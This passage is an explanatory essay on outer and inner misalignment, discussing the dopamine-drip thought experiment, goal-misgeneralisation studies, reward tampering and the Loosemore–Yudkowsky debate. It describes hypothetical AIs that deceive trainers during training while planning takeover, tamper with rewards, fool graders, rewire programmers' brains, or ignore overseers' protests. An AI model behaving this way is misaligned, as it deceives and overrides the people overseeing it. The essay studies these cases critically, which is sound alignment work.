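The test also applies to the objective, not to the harm a particular machine does. The goal ln p from the worked example fails it even if the AI stops early and does hardly any damage. A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a similar case. A weak robot that aims to beat someone at chess is harmless because it can only look for good moves, but a stronger one might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. On Hubinger's definition, the objective is equally flawed in both robots. A happiness goal can therefore be outer misaligned even in a machine that can only tell jokes.

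Commenters on Hubinger's definition pointed out that a model could score perfectly on a finite dataset by memorising the answers, which tells us little about its intentions. Hubinger replied that he meant optimal performance on every input the model ever receives, including those after training. But he conceded that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down. For example, if a camera scores smiles in a comedy club, there is no agreed way to score a planet of people with surgically altered faces.

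The verdict also depends on what people would judge bad. AISafety.info adds in a footnote that some pure hedonists would not agree that the heroin leaves out anything of value.

### When the objective was right

In 2019 inner misalignment was largely a theoretical worry. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then reported what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It had learned to go right, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

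*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own reward. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities but used them for the wrong purpose, whereas the stuck agent had lost its abilities. The first failure also led to a lower score, since an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1.

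Langosco and colleagues turn this difference into a formal definition. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward and gives the path a probability p_agt(τ). The other treats it as an unoptimised device that pursues nothing and gives the path a probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the reward it trained on and, on average,

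p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

so that goal-directed behaviour is the better explanation. The definition does not require anyone to look inside the network. Shah and colleagues likewise say that a system can misgeneralise a goal without having any internal representation of one.

The drip is a different kind of failure from the CoinRun agent's, because the drip machine does as well as possible by its stated goal, while the agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on. The two failures also need different fixes. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, because the agent could then learn that the coin mattered and the right-hand wall did not. More varied training would not help an AI whose reward is human pleasure, because if the training included people on drips, the AI would be rewarded for using them.

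Greater ability does not fix either failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is biased, a more accurate world model can make the outcome worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

### Code, rewards and instructions

The term "outer misalignment" fits a hand-written utility function well. The machine has that function by design, so no training process can give it a different goal. If the machine plans competently and still puts people on a drip, the mismatch must lie between the function and what its designers wanted.

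A training reward allows more possibilities, which Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts by behaviour. In a new environment, a trained system may act incompetently, competently and well, or competently but badly. In the last case, Ngo considers how the original reward function would score the behaviour. He calls it outer misalignment if the score is high and inner misalignment if the score is low. The table applies this test to several versions of Hibbard's plan to reward machines for smiles.

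| What earned the reward | What the AI does later | Original reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any face that a camera system classifies as smiling | Freezes people's faces into smiles | High | Outer |
| Smiles that human raters judge to be real amusement | Freezes people's faces into smiles | Low | Inner |
| Any face that a camera system classifies as smiling | Tells jokes at funerals, where nobody smiles | Low | Inner |
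| Any face that a camera system classifies as smiling | Rewrites the camera system's output | High, but only after tampering | Disputed |

The first two rows both end in frozen faces, so a visitor who saw only the faces could not tell which kind of misalignment had produced them. Both kinds can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which equates goal misspecification with outer alignment failure, describes a system that receives an imperfect goal and also generalises it badly.

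The sources disagree about how to classify reward tampering. AISafety.info classifies an AI that sets its own reward to the maximum as outer misaligned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, which would make it inner misalignment. Ngo thinks neither label is quite right and gives tampering its own category.

Someone who types "make people happy" into a chatbot is not setting its training objective. The request is only an input, as a maze is for the door-seeking agent. Whether a literal response is outer or inner misalignment therefore depends on what the chatbot's trainers rewarded, not on the user's wording. Suppose the chatbot controlled some drug pumps and responded with the drip. If its trainers had rewarded it for carrying out requests to the letter, the misalignment would be outer. If they had rewarded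 sensible interpretations and it had still learned to take requests literally, the misalignment would be inner.

One can stretch the terms "inner" and "outer" misalignment by treating the prompt as the specification. Shah and colleagues do something like this with the language model Gopher. They gave it ten example dialogues about sums with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, in which the computer requests the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. When they gave Gopher 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering. The prompt was correct but Gopher generalised from it wrongly, so this is an inner failure in the stretched sense.

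The drip is harder to classify this way. The formula ln p scores the drip highly, but whether the drip satisfies the English instruction "make people happy" depends on what the instruction means. Someone who thinks the instruction plainly excludes the drip would say that the chatbot misunderstood a good instruction.

### One failure, two labels

Rohin Shah, who worked on the sphere and Gopher examples, quizzed more than ten full-time alignment researchers to see how they used the labels. In one scenario, developers train an AI to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers check each request and merge the useful ones, and the AI receives a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements.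 Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment.

Another scenario added one detail to the original story. The AI had noticed that it was being trained and wrote useful requests only to trick the programmers, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms. Almost all of the researchers called this inner misalignment. These answers cannot both be right, because the original story is compatible with the added detail. If the fuller version is clearly inner misalignment, the shorter one must be inner or ambiguous.

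The quiz was informal and the group was small, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. Some may also have assumed that a scenario with no mention of trickery involved none. But more careful reading would not remove one cause of the inconsistency, which is that every reward in training fits two different objectives. If the developers' objective was "how useful the request is, as judged by a programmer", the farms score badly and the failure is inner. If it was "the chance that a programmer clicks merge", they score well and the failure is outer. Similarly, if trainers pressed a button whenever someone smiled, and nobody's face was ever frozen, no fact about the training settles whether a frozen face would have counted.

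One option is to look only at the feedback the AI actually received. If that feedback was bad, the failure is outer misalignment, and if it was good but the AI generalised it badly, the failure is inner. The pull-request case is then inner if good feedback means rewarding useful pull requests. If good feedback also requires that the AI wrote them for the right reasons, the trickery version becomes outer, because the programmers rewarded a deception.

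Ngo's essay also classifies misbehaviour by its main cause. A failure is outer if that cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was the system's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others. Ngo suggests measuring this by how much the trainers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. If penalising a few examples of drugged but smiling people would have kept an AI from using the drip, its failure was outer. If the AI would have come to use the drip under almost any rewards, the failure was inner. Many real cases will be a mixture, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a trained system does.

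Ngo then gives a definition based on what a system represents internally, not just on how it behaves. On this definition, a system is misaligned if the outcomes it values for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences, and the misalignment is outer to the extent that different rewards could have prevented it. Whether a failure counts as outer can therefore change as training methods improve. Rewards currently depend on what a system does, but some researchers have proposed rewards that also depend on activity inside the network. If that worked, trainers could penalise a network for planning a drip before it used one, and failures that had looked inner would count as outer. Ngo regards this as an advantage because faults in the rewards are easier to see and fix.

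A last version covers systems that keep learning after deployment. If an AI began handing out opiates and a little negative feedback would have stopped it, Ngo would blame the trainers' choice of rewards and call the failure outer misalignment. If feedback barely changed its goals, the cause would have to be its earlier rewards or its biases. Ngo treats the difference between these cases as a spectrum.

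### Turner's objection to the split

Shah concluded that the two terms work better as parts of a plan than as names for failures. In that plan, developers devise good feedback, then look for new situations in which the AI would misbehave and correct its behaviour there. Alex Turner rejects a more ambitious plan, in which developers write an objective that is safe to maximise and then build an AI that cares only about maximising it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that both steps are harder than the original problem and that neither is necessary.

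Turner's first complaint is about the AI that the plan would ultimately produce. If developers want diamonds but build an AI that cares about how highly a grader rates its plans for making them, the AI does not care about diamonds, and it always has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that any such grader would have exploitable errors, because there are enormously many possible plans and the AI searching through them would be superintelligent. He would prefer an AI that cares about diamonds directly.

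He also denies that a reward has to describe what the trainer wants. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat for lifting its front paws, without valuing lifted paws. Turner compares the reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like one. If he is right, a reward for smiles could fail Hubinger's test and still produce an AI that cares about people's happiness. The result would depend on how rewards for smiles turn into motives inside the network, which Turner calls the bottleneck problem in alignment.

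Turner's main evidence comes from people, whose brains contain reward circuitry that can be stimulated directly. He cites a woman whose doctors placed an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable and over two years spent whole days pressing the button that delivered it. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used. The circuitry would thus fail as an outer objective, yet it helped to form people who love their families and soldiers who throw themselves on grenades to save their friends. Turner infers that human values are inner alignment failures relative to that circuitry, and that no other process is known to have produced them.

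This is a good reason not to assume that a badly chosen reward must produce an AI that wants the drip, but it is a weaker reason for optimism. The woman presumably valued her family before she had the electrode, yet she sought help only after they pressured her. Perhaps other people's values look so independent of their reward circuitry partly because they have no button to press. Nobody knows how to choose rewards that would reliably give an AI humane values this way. The argument also doesn't apply to a hand-written utility function, because a machine built to maximise a formula has no other values for training to shape.

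### What the outer label leaves open

The original drip is correctly called outer misalignment because the stated goal differs from the intended one, so the fix is to change the objective instead of collecting more examples. The label doesn't settle whether the machine has made a mistake. Hubinger's definition concerns models that perform optimally on an objective, so it assumes a system that carries the objective through to the end. Loosemore could agree that the engineers wrote a bad objective and still hold that a highly intelligent machine would not carry it out against their protests. Anyone who thinks the machine reasons well and merely wants something else needs a separate argument for that view.

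## Is forcing happiness on people a reasoning error?

Defenders of the reasoning-error view argue that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would be too clever to conclude that "make people happy" called for forcing everyone onto a dopamine drip. Most people would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and defenders of the view think a machine deserves the same verdict. If they are right, the machines in the stories about drips, jars and smiley faces could not exist.

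### Telling a face from a drawing

Hibbard objected in 2006 that Yudkowsky's story contradicts itself, because an AI able to control the galaxy could tell a smiley face from a person. He added that even simple neural networks could learn that distinction, and that recent systems were already good at identifying particular people in surveillance video.

The two men had already argued about this by email. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a drawing from a face. A computer stores pictures as strings of ones and zeros, so it can tell two different pictures apart by checking whether the strings match. The hard part is putting them in the category the trainer has in mind. Yudkowsky reversed his story of the tank detector to show this. Suppose the trainers had wanted to detect cloudy days, used the same photographs, and were dismayed to find that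 the network had learned to detect tanks. They would have called it stupid for missing the weather. He wrote that a network the size of a planet, trained on the same examples, would have failed in the same way as the army's small one.

Three days later, Hibbard (2006) replied under the same heading that people agree about most categories, and almost unanimously about which things are human. He argued that people rely on this agreement to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn it too. But he added a condition: the machine will classify things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

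The argument depends mostly on that condition. An AI that earns reward by agreeing with people has a reason to use their categories, but one that earns reward whenever its smile detector fires does not, even if it knows exactly where people would draw the line. Hibbard's description of a better design does not show that a bad one is impossible. He was no longer defending the bad one. He had given up hard-wired recognition of emotions, and wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

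The same gap reappeared in the 2012 *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn them, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to maximise human values to getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution and put their disagreement down to different intuitions.

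Hibbard later moved closer to his critics. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines the head of a corporation telling a very capable AI to maximise profits. The AI would commit harmful acts whenever it could escape the legal consequences, because its instructions didn't include social norms. Hibbard also treats Bostrom's perverse instantiation as a real design problem. He proposes having the AI judge outcomes at one time by the values of people at another, so that people today could decide whether a future of contented people in jars counts as a success.

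### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore turned Hibbard's complaint into an argument about how engineers build minds. He thinks the drip seems plausible only to people who picture one kind of machine, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Its knowledge consists of symbols that each stand for something definite in the world, and rules of logic combine them into statements with degrees of truth. A separate goal system stores goals as statements of the same kind, breaks them into subgoals, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility.

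His alternative is "swarm relaxation", a design made of many small units that need not stand for anything on their own. The units adjust to one another through weak constraints, each of which the system tries to satisfy but can override if enough others conflict with it. People seem to read bad handwriting this way. A smudged letter might be an "a" or an "o", and the rest of the word, the sentence and the topic together make one reading more likely. Loosemore expects the machine's goals to work like this too. When it considered the drip, it would weigh everything it knew about happiness, including that people were running away from the needles, so no single definition could settle the matter.

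Loosemore's evidence is that nobody has built a logical AI with general human-level intelligence, while about seven billion swarm systems, namely people, already exist. This assumes that human minds work by weak constraints, an idea he takes from 1980s research on neural networks. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he acknowledges that nobody had built a complete AI of the swarm type either.

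Neural networks, which he counts as relatives of swarm systems, have since become the usual way to build AI, so the comparison still holds up. But a neural network can still fail to learn a sensible goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to ignore the coin. Many weak influences can correct a plan only if training has produced the right influences.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

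Loosemore next argues that the logical machine contradicts itself. He thinks the people who tell these stories assume that once the machine reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. It may give the conclusion a degree of certainty, say 90%, but it never checks whether the process that produced the figure was sound. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

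A superintelligent machine would also know a good deal about its own weaknesses. Loosemore lists five:

- Abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, so the machine can't be certain that something is a true instance of one.
- New information can overturn what it knows.
- Its probabilities may contain many kinds of unavoidable error.
- Engineers may keep revising its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects on its conclusions.
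- Limited resources force it to cut searches short, and a conclusion may depend on where it stopped.

The machine therefore knows that it is fallible but must act as if it were not. When its programmers explain that the drip plan comes from a design error, they give it strong evidence of a kind of failure it knows it is prone to, yet it carries on with the plan. Loosemore adds that, as beginners in AI learn, a massive contradiction at the core of a reasoning system spreads irrationality through its knowledge and eventually makes the system fail.

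The longer version adds that if an AI dismisses overwhelming evidence about the drip, it has probably dismissed inconvenient evidence before, perhaps throughout its development. Loosemore asks how such a machine could have become superintelligent.

People who believe the stories often accuse doubters of expecting a machine to share human values. Loosemore replies that his argument does not rely on any values. He claims that the machine is inconsistent, which would be a fault whatever its goals were. His argument is appealing because, if it worked, it would rule out the drip without anyone having to write down human values.

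Loosemore cites the Golem Genie as evidence that people assume the doctrine, and calls the genie's "literalness" a clear statement of it. But a genie that is literal in Muehlhauser and Helm's sense could doubt all its forecasts and still not count a vague protest as part of its instructions.

### The machine that repairs itself

In the 2014 paper, Loosemore predicts that a logical AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. It would drop the doctrine and take as much context into account as possible, becoming a swarm system. The longer version suggests that developers would recruit the AI to help redesign itself long before it had access to any dopamine. The AI would recommend the change because it expected to become less stable otherwise, not because of human values.

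The longer version's abstract is also more cautious. The original abstract says that the machine would "make itself safe", while the later one says it would make itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer". Yet the longer version still concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI will never force anyone onto a drip.

Even the cautious prediction is missing a step. A machine that maximises pleasure has a good reason to fix faults in its reasoning, because it will then find better ways of producing pleasure, but it has no obvious reason to change its goal. After the repair, it might take more care over doses and infections but still use the drip. Loosemore says the redesign would have a useful side effect, since code that checks the machine's plans against its designers' intentions would always make the final decision. The outcome would then depend on what that code does.

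### Asking the programmers first

In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky warned against imagining a ghost in the machine, an inner agent that reads the AI's code and declines to follow the bad parts. Loosemore replies that no ghost is necessary. Programmers could write "checking code" that compares the AI's plan with what they say they intended, and steps in if the two differ. Yudkowsky had called a check of this sort "an extremely good idea" in his paper, but then raised a difficulty. If an AI prefers whatever most satisfies its programmers, rewiring their brains may satisfy them more than any change to the code could.

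Loosemore finds this absurd, because an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would have to consult them about the rewiring too. In a version for the IEET, he accuses Yudkowsky of designing the machine to fail by assuming, without saying so, that efficiency matters more than everything else. If designers made efficiency a low priority, he says, the scenario would no longer follow.

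Loosemore and Yudkowsky describe different machines. Loosemore's must not carry out any plan until the programmers approve it, and this rule covers rewiring. Yudkowsky's machine tries to maximise a score, the programmers' satisfaction, which it can raise by changing the programmers. Yudkowsky argues that rewiring might fulfil the preference more completely, which would remain true wherever efficiency ranked on the list. The passage Loosemore quotes does not mention efficiency.

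Loosemore's rule is an improvement if programmers can write it. They would have to define what counts as a plan and what counts as approval, and the AI would still choose how to describe its plans. If the AI also scores higher for plans that win approval, it has a reason to search for the most persuasive description, much as a search through possible futures can find a "marketing world".

Yudkowsky also warned that programmers can get even a "Do What I Mean" instruction wrong. A modest version existed long ago. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls learning to program on a machine with a command of that name. After an error, she could type "DWIM" and the machine would try to infer what she had meant. It was right surprisingly often. But it did this only when she entered the command, and the machine had no goal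 of its own that a wrong guess might serve.

### Doubting a belief and keeping a goal

When Loosemore's longer version appeared on a forum, several readers rejected its account of what the machine holds fixed. In the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one commenter writes that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser do not believe the doctrine at all. In this commenter's view, the AI listens to the protests, understands them and updates its beliefs to include the fact that its programmers now consider its goal a mistake. But its goal is to make people happy, however its code defines that, and not to do what its programmers want, so the news makes little difference to its actions.

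Doubt about its own forecasts can restrain an AI that maximizes expected utility. Suppose the drip scores 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, while better medicine and longer holidays score a certain 50. An AI that is 99% sure the drip will work gives it an expected score of 99. If the engineers then show that the AI's forecasts are unreliable, its confidence might fall to 70%, but the drip would still score higher, at 70 to 50. At 40% confidence, the AI would choose the medicine and holidays, at least until it could run a trial of the drip. Learning that people hate the idea of the drip would not restrain the AI in this way, because it changes neither the chance that the drip produces pleasure nor the score for pleasure.

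Another commenter proposed "goal infallibility" as a better name for what the stories assume. The commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a state that it extracted from training data. This AI might accept advice about how to do so, but arguments about true happiness or human rights would be irrelevant to it because they don't bear on brain chemistry. A different AI might have the goal of doing whatever its programmers say will make people happy. The programmers could convince it that it had misunderstood them, but nobody could convince it to listen to all of humanity instead.

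Loosemore rejected the reply. He wrote that he had invented the doctrine to summarise what his opponents plainly say, which is that the AI chooses an action, has massive evidence that the action is inconsistent with the goal statement meant to justify it, and sticks to the literal interpretation anyway. He also reported that Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose predictions of ruthless machines the paper attacks, had accepted in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the systems he was discussing.

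Whether the evidence conflicts with the goal depends on how the goal is specified. If the goal is happiness in the ordinary sense, and the machine has to work out what that means, people's protests are evidence that the drip doesn't achieve it, and an AI that ignored them would be reasoning badly. If the goal is a formula for brain chemistry, the protests are evidence only that people dislike the formula. One commenter thought each side found its own picture of a goal obvious, with some imagining "make humans happy" followed by a petabyte of detail about what that is, and others, including Loosemore, imagining a goal that leaves the details open to investigation or human input.

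The same ambiguity affects the contradiction with which Loosemore opens his paper, that an AI could be superintelligent and yet believe benevolence might involve force. A reader of the longer version replied with the example of an AI whose programmers define benevolence as a predicate, B001. The AI might realise that people would prefer another predicate, B002, but nothing in a program that maximises B001 would make it switch. Loosemore answered that he had meant benevolence in its normal sense, and that he wrote the paper to examine the gap between the code and normal usage. But a machine could force people onto a drip without believing that this is benevolent in the normal sense, because it may have no interest in benevolence.

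Commenters also noticed that Loosemore had described the doctrine in two ways. In his essay, the AI cannot consider that its reasoning has gone wrong. In a later comment, it knows that its programming is bad and that the consequences will be catastrophic, but its hard-wiring makes it go ahead. One commenter distinguished between doing dumb things because you think they are correct and realising they are dumb but being "tragically compelled to do them anyway". Loosemore saw no substantial difference and said he had meant something close to the second. He blamed any vagueness on the people who had proposed such machines.

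The alleged contradiction appears in only one of these machines. An AI that knows it makes mistakes but cannot consider that it has made one holds two conflicting attitudes. The compelled machine can believe that the programmers wanted something else and that the drip maximises pleasure, and both beliefs may be true. Calling it "compelled" may even suggest too much inner conflict, since it need not have any opposing motive. Loosemore's critics argue that the compelled machine is possible, and his argument from fallibility does not apply to it.

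Loosemore also suggested that designers make friendliness an instrumental goal. Everyone in the debate accepts that a machine will revise an instrumental goal when evidence shows that it isn't serving the final one, so the machine would revise a bad definition of friendliness. Another commenter asked what the final goal would then be. Loosemore proposed a long, "vague and generous" statement that would include language about avoiding extremes and stipulate that friendliness should override every other instrumental goal. The commenter replied that this came close to telling the machine to do it right, and that if friendliness overrode everything else, a mistake in coding it could kill everyone. Loosemore said he didn't think goals written as sentences worked anyway. He would rather give no goal special status and guard against drift with a very large number of contextual constraints.

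### From a contradiction to a forecast

Later in the thread, Loosemore conceded that with certain types of planning mechanism "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" that his paper had criticised. He wasn't worried, because he expected such mechanisms to produce incoherent behaviour all the time, so that an AI that relied on one would never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity.

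After the concession, the drip machine is possible, and Loosemore is predicting that it would never become capable. A logical contradiction would have made it impossible under any design. His prediction is about how particular designs learn and what competent engineers will choose to build. One commenter thought such an AI could exist, given enough assumptions, but was less sure that competent and benign programmers would make one. The five facts about fallibility can't answer these questions, which need evidence from working systems.

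The forecast that such an AI would fail before it became dangerous is convincing for some designs. A planner that ignored evidence about whether its plans worked would fail at simple tasks like cooking dinner, long before it could put anyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore describes this kind of machine when he asks how an AI that ignored inconvenient truths could have become superintelligent.

But a machine with a bad goal need not ignore evidence of that kind. In the earlier example with ten units of effort, an AI that maximised only pleasure would look sensible until it had put half of them into pleasure, and until then it could learn as much as any other system. Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser also behaves well while it is weak. Neither machine makes a long series of mistakes that would have limited its learning.

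AlphaGo is a small piece of evidence against the forecast. It became better than the best human players while its goal of winning at Go stayed fixed. Loosemore could fairly object that the rules of Go define winning completely, so there was no vague goal to misread, and that a board game requires little knowledge of the world. The example shows only that a fixed goal does not prevent great skill in a narrow field.

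### Is common sense part of intelligence?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a complaint much like Hibbard's. He thinks the disaster stories require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. They also assume that engineers gifted enough to build such a machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so no engineer could forget to add them.

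The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers him in *Human Compatible* (2019). He agrees that a capable machine will balance conflicting goals, since decision theory has included this from its early days. But the machine's goals may leave out some things people care about, and the standard way of designing AI gives it no reason to take those into account. A machine could skillfully balance pleasure, health and long life and give no weight to autonomy.

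Russell's reply does not refute Pinker's point about testing. Engineers test their systems, and would presumably notice an AI that began ordering large numbers of drips. Tests help less if the bad behaviour appears only once the AI has more power than it had during testing. Pinker's point therefore counts most strongly against stories in which the first version takes over the world.

Mitchell's more fundamental objection is to Russell's definition of intelligence, on which an entity is intelligent, roughly, if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. That definition allows any objective, as does the orthogonality thesis, and Mitchell doubts that intelligence works this way. In people, it is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular social and cultural environment. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience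 supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which somebody could insert a goal. She thinks a generally intelligent AI would more likely develop its goals through its own upbringing, as people do.

Her column also gives a household example of literal optimisation. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions detected by the front bumper. The cleaner started driving backwards. Pinker and Mitchell can both accept this story, since nobody would call the cleaner intelligent. It supports the claim that a machine can score well while defeating the purpose of the score, but it cannot show that a machine that thoroughly understood human life would do the same.

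If Mitchell is right about how minds develop, engineers may never be able to build a superintelligence and then give it the goal "maximise pleasure". That would ease the worry about hand-written goals like those in the older stories, but the machine could still develop cruel goals through its upbringing, as some intelligent people raised in human societies have. Mitchell concludes that researchers cannot even define the problem properly without a better theory of intelligence.

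Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "intelligence". Loosemore complains that some researchers have replaced the everyday meaning with a technical one that lets them apply the word to a single-minded optimiser. He and Pinker are entitled to the everyday meaning, under which a machine that put people on drips might not count as intelligent. But the people affected would care about what the machine could do. In a warning that Mitchell quotes, Russell describes a "highly competent machine" combined with people who cannot specify their preferences perfectly. His warning does not depend on calling that machine intelligent.

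In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) defends a version of the reasoning-error view, arguing that competence itself requires human-like values. He cites Loosemore and agrees that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. He argues that so many variables interact in an open environment that no physical computer could evaluate every possible outcome. This is his version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision. In his view, people cope because evolution gave them values that direct their attention to what is relevant. Without values, an intelligence would have nothing to narrow its search, and Heylighen concludes that any realistic utility function would be impossible to compute.

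This is a good argument against a machine that literally maximises over every possible outcome. An effective machine would have to take shortcuts, so it would need some way to judge which facts are relevant. But relevance depends on the goal. For a machine that maximises pleasure, the supply of dopamine and the strength of people's resistance are both relevant. It could learn which facts to attend to from its own successes and failures, or from watching people, without adopting their goals. Heylighen himself accepts that badly specified goals are a problem in reinforcement learning, where systems exploit loopholes in their rewards without a complete model of the consequences.

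## Can an AI understand what was meant and still not pursue it?

On the goal-difference view, an AI could know that nobody wanted the dopamine drip and still use it, because its goal is defined in terms of pleasure rather than what people want. Similarly, a con artist has to understand what the victim hopes for, but doesn't therefore want to help. Loosemore's critics can describe such an AI without contradiction, but they still need a reason to think that great intelligence would not give it a motive to do what people want.

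### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the usual reason for thinking that an AI could understand what was meant and still not pursue it. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another that calculates digits of pi forever. He thinks engineers would find such goals easier to build than human values.

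The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so his thesis is compatible with the view that some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could be a brilliant planner either way.

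The thesis also resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom says the thesis would still hold even if Hume were wrong, because an AI might have desires strong enough to override any belief that motivates by itself, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such a belief.

All of this concerns what is possible. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people defend the modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely, or even that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) keeps to the modest claim, that training an AI to reason very well does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. That claim is enough to answer someone who says the drip machine could not exist, but it does not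 estimate how often engineers would build one.

Some critics attack the stronger claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, rejects a "practical version" of the thesis because he thinks it would stop anyone from seeing education as a way to improve people morally. Heylighen argues from how intelligence evolved that competence requires human-like values. Bostrom expects evolved aliens to care about food, injury and their offspring, but sees no reason why an engineered AI must care about any of them.

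### Why the designers have to choose first

If a machine will eventually understand people better than they understand themselves, its designers might hope to leave the difficult part to the machine. Defenders of the goal-difference view compare three routes they could take:

- **Meaning in general.** The designers work out how sentences get their meaning, build an AI that follows the real meaning of its instructions, and tell it to satisfy their preferences.
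- **Preference in general.** They work out what it is for anyone to prefer something, and build an AI that discovers what people prefer and provides it.
- **Human preference directly.** They work out what people value and write that into the AI themselves.

Getting an AI to understand what instructions mean may require solving thousands of separate problems, and people may be unable to explain what "be friendly" means without first understanding human values. This approach looks the easiest of the three because it leaves most of the work to the AI. But even an AI that understood every instruction would need a goal of carrying them out, and a careless version of that goal could be disastrous in many ways. The other two approaches specify the goal itself, so success with either would determine what the AI pursues.

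The designers cannot leave the choice of goal to the finished superintelligence, because the early version from which it develops already needs one. They have to write that goal when neither they nor the AI understands human values well. An instruction such as "once you understand what we value, adopt it as your goal" has the same problem, because it needs a test for what counts as the right values, and the designers must write that test at the start too. If they get the test slightly wrong, the later AI will be able to see the error but may have no reason to correct it.

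This argument applies best to goals written in code. Language models have learned a great deal about what people mean without anyone solving the problem of meaning, and Matthew Barnett has cited GPT-4 to argue that human values are easier to specify than the older arguments assumed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to simply assuming that a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions so poorly that it had to be given its goals in such a primitive way. Developers can also use one model to help train the next, which eases the problem of timing if the first model is trying to help.

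### Two senses of "doesn't care"

People often sum up the goal-difference view by saying that the AI knows what its makers meant but doesn't care. This can describe two quite different machines.

The drip machine doesn't care what its makers intended, but it does pursue the goal they stated. If the engineers proved that good dinners produced more pleasure than dopamine, it would switch to making dinners. An AI can also be indifferent to the stated goal. Suppose that training for human pleasure left an AI wanting to collect seashells. It might produce pleasure while its trainers were watching, but the proof about dinners would change its plans only if dinners affected how many shells it could collect.

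The drip machine is a case of outer misalignment and the shell collector a case of inner misalignment, so rewording the goal could fix only the drip machine. The phrase "doesn't care" suits the shell collector better, because the drip machine's problem is that only its stated goal affects what it does. Both descriptions show that an AI could understand people's intentions without caring about them, but they don't show that a real AI won't care.

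Suppose the drip machine assigns a value of 10 to using the drip and 5 to asking people first. Protests change neither value, so it uses the drip anyway.

### An AI that is unsure what "happy" means

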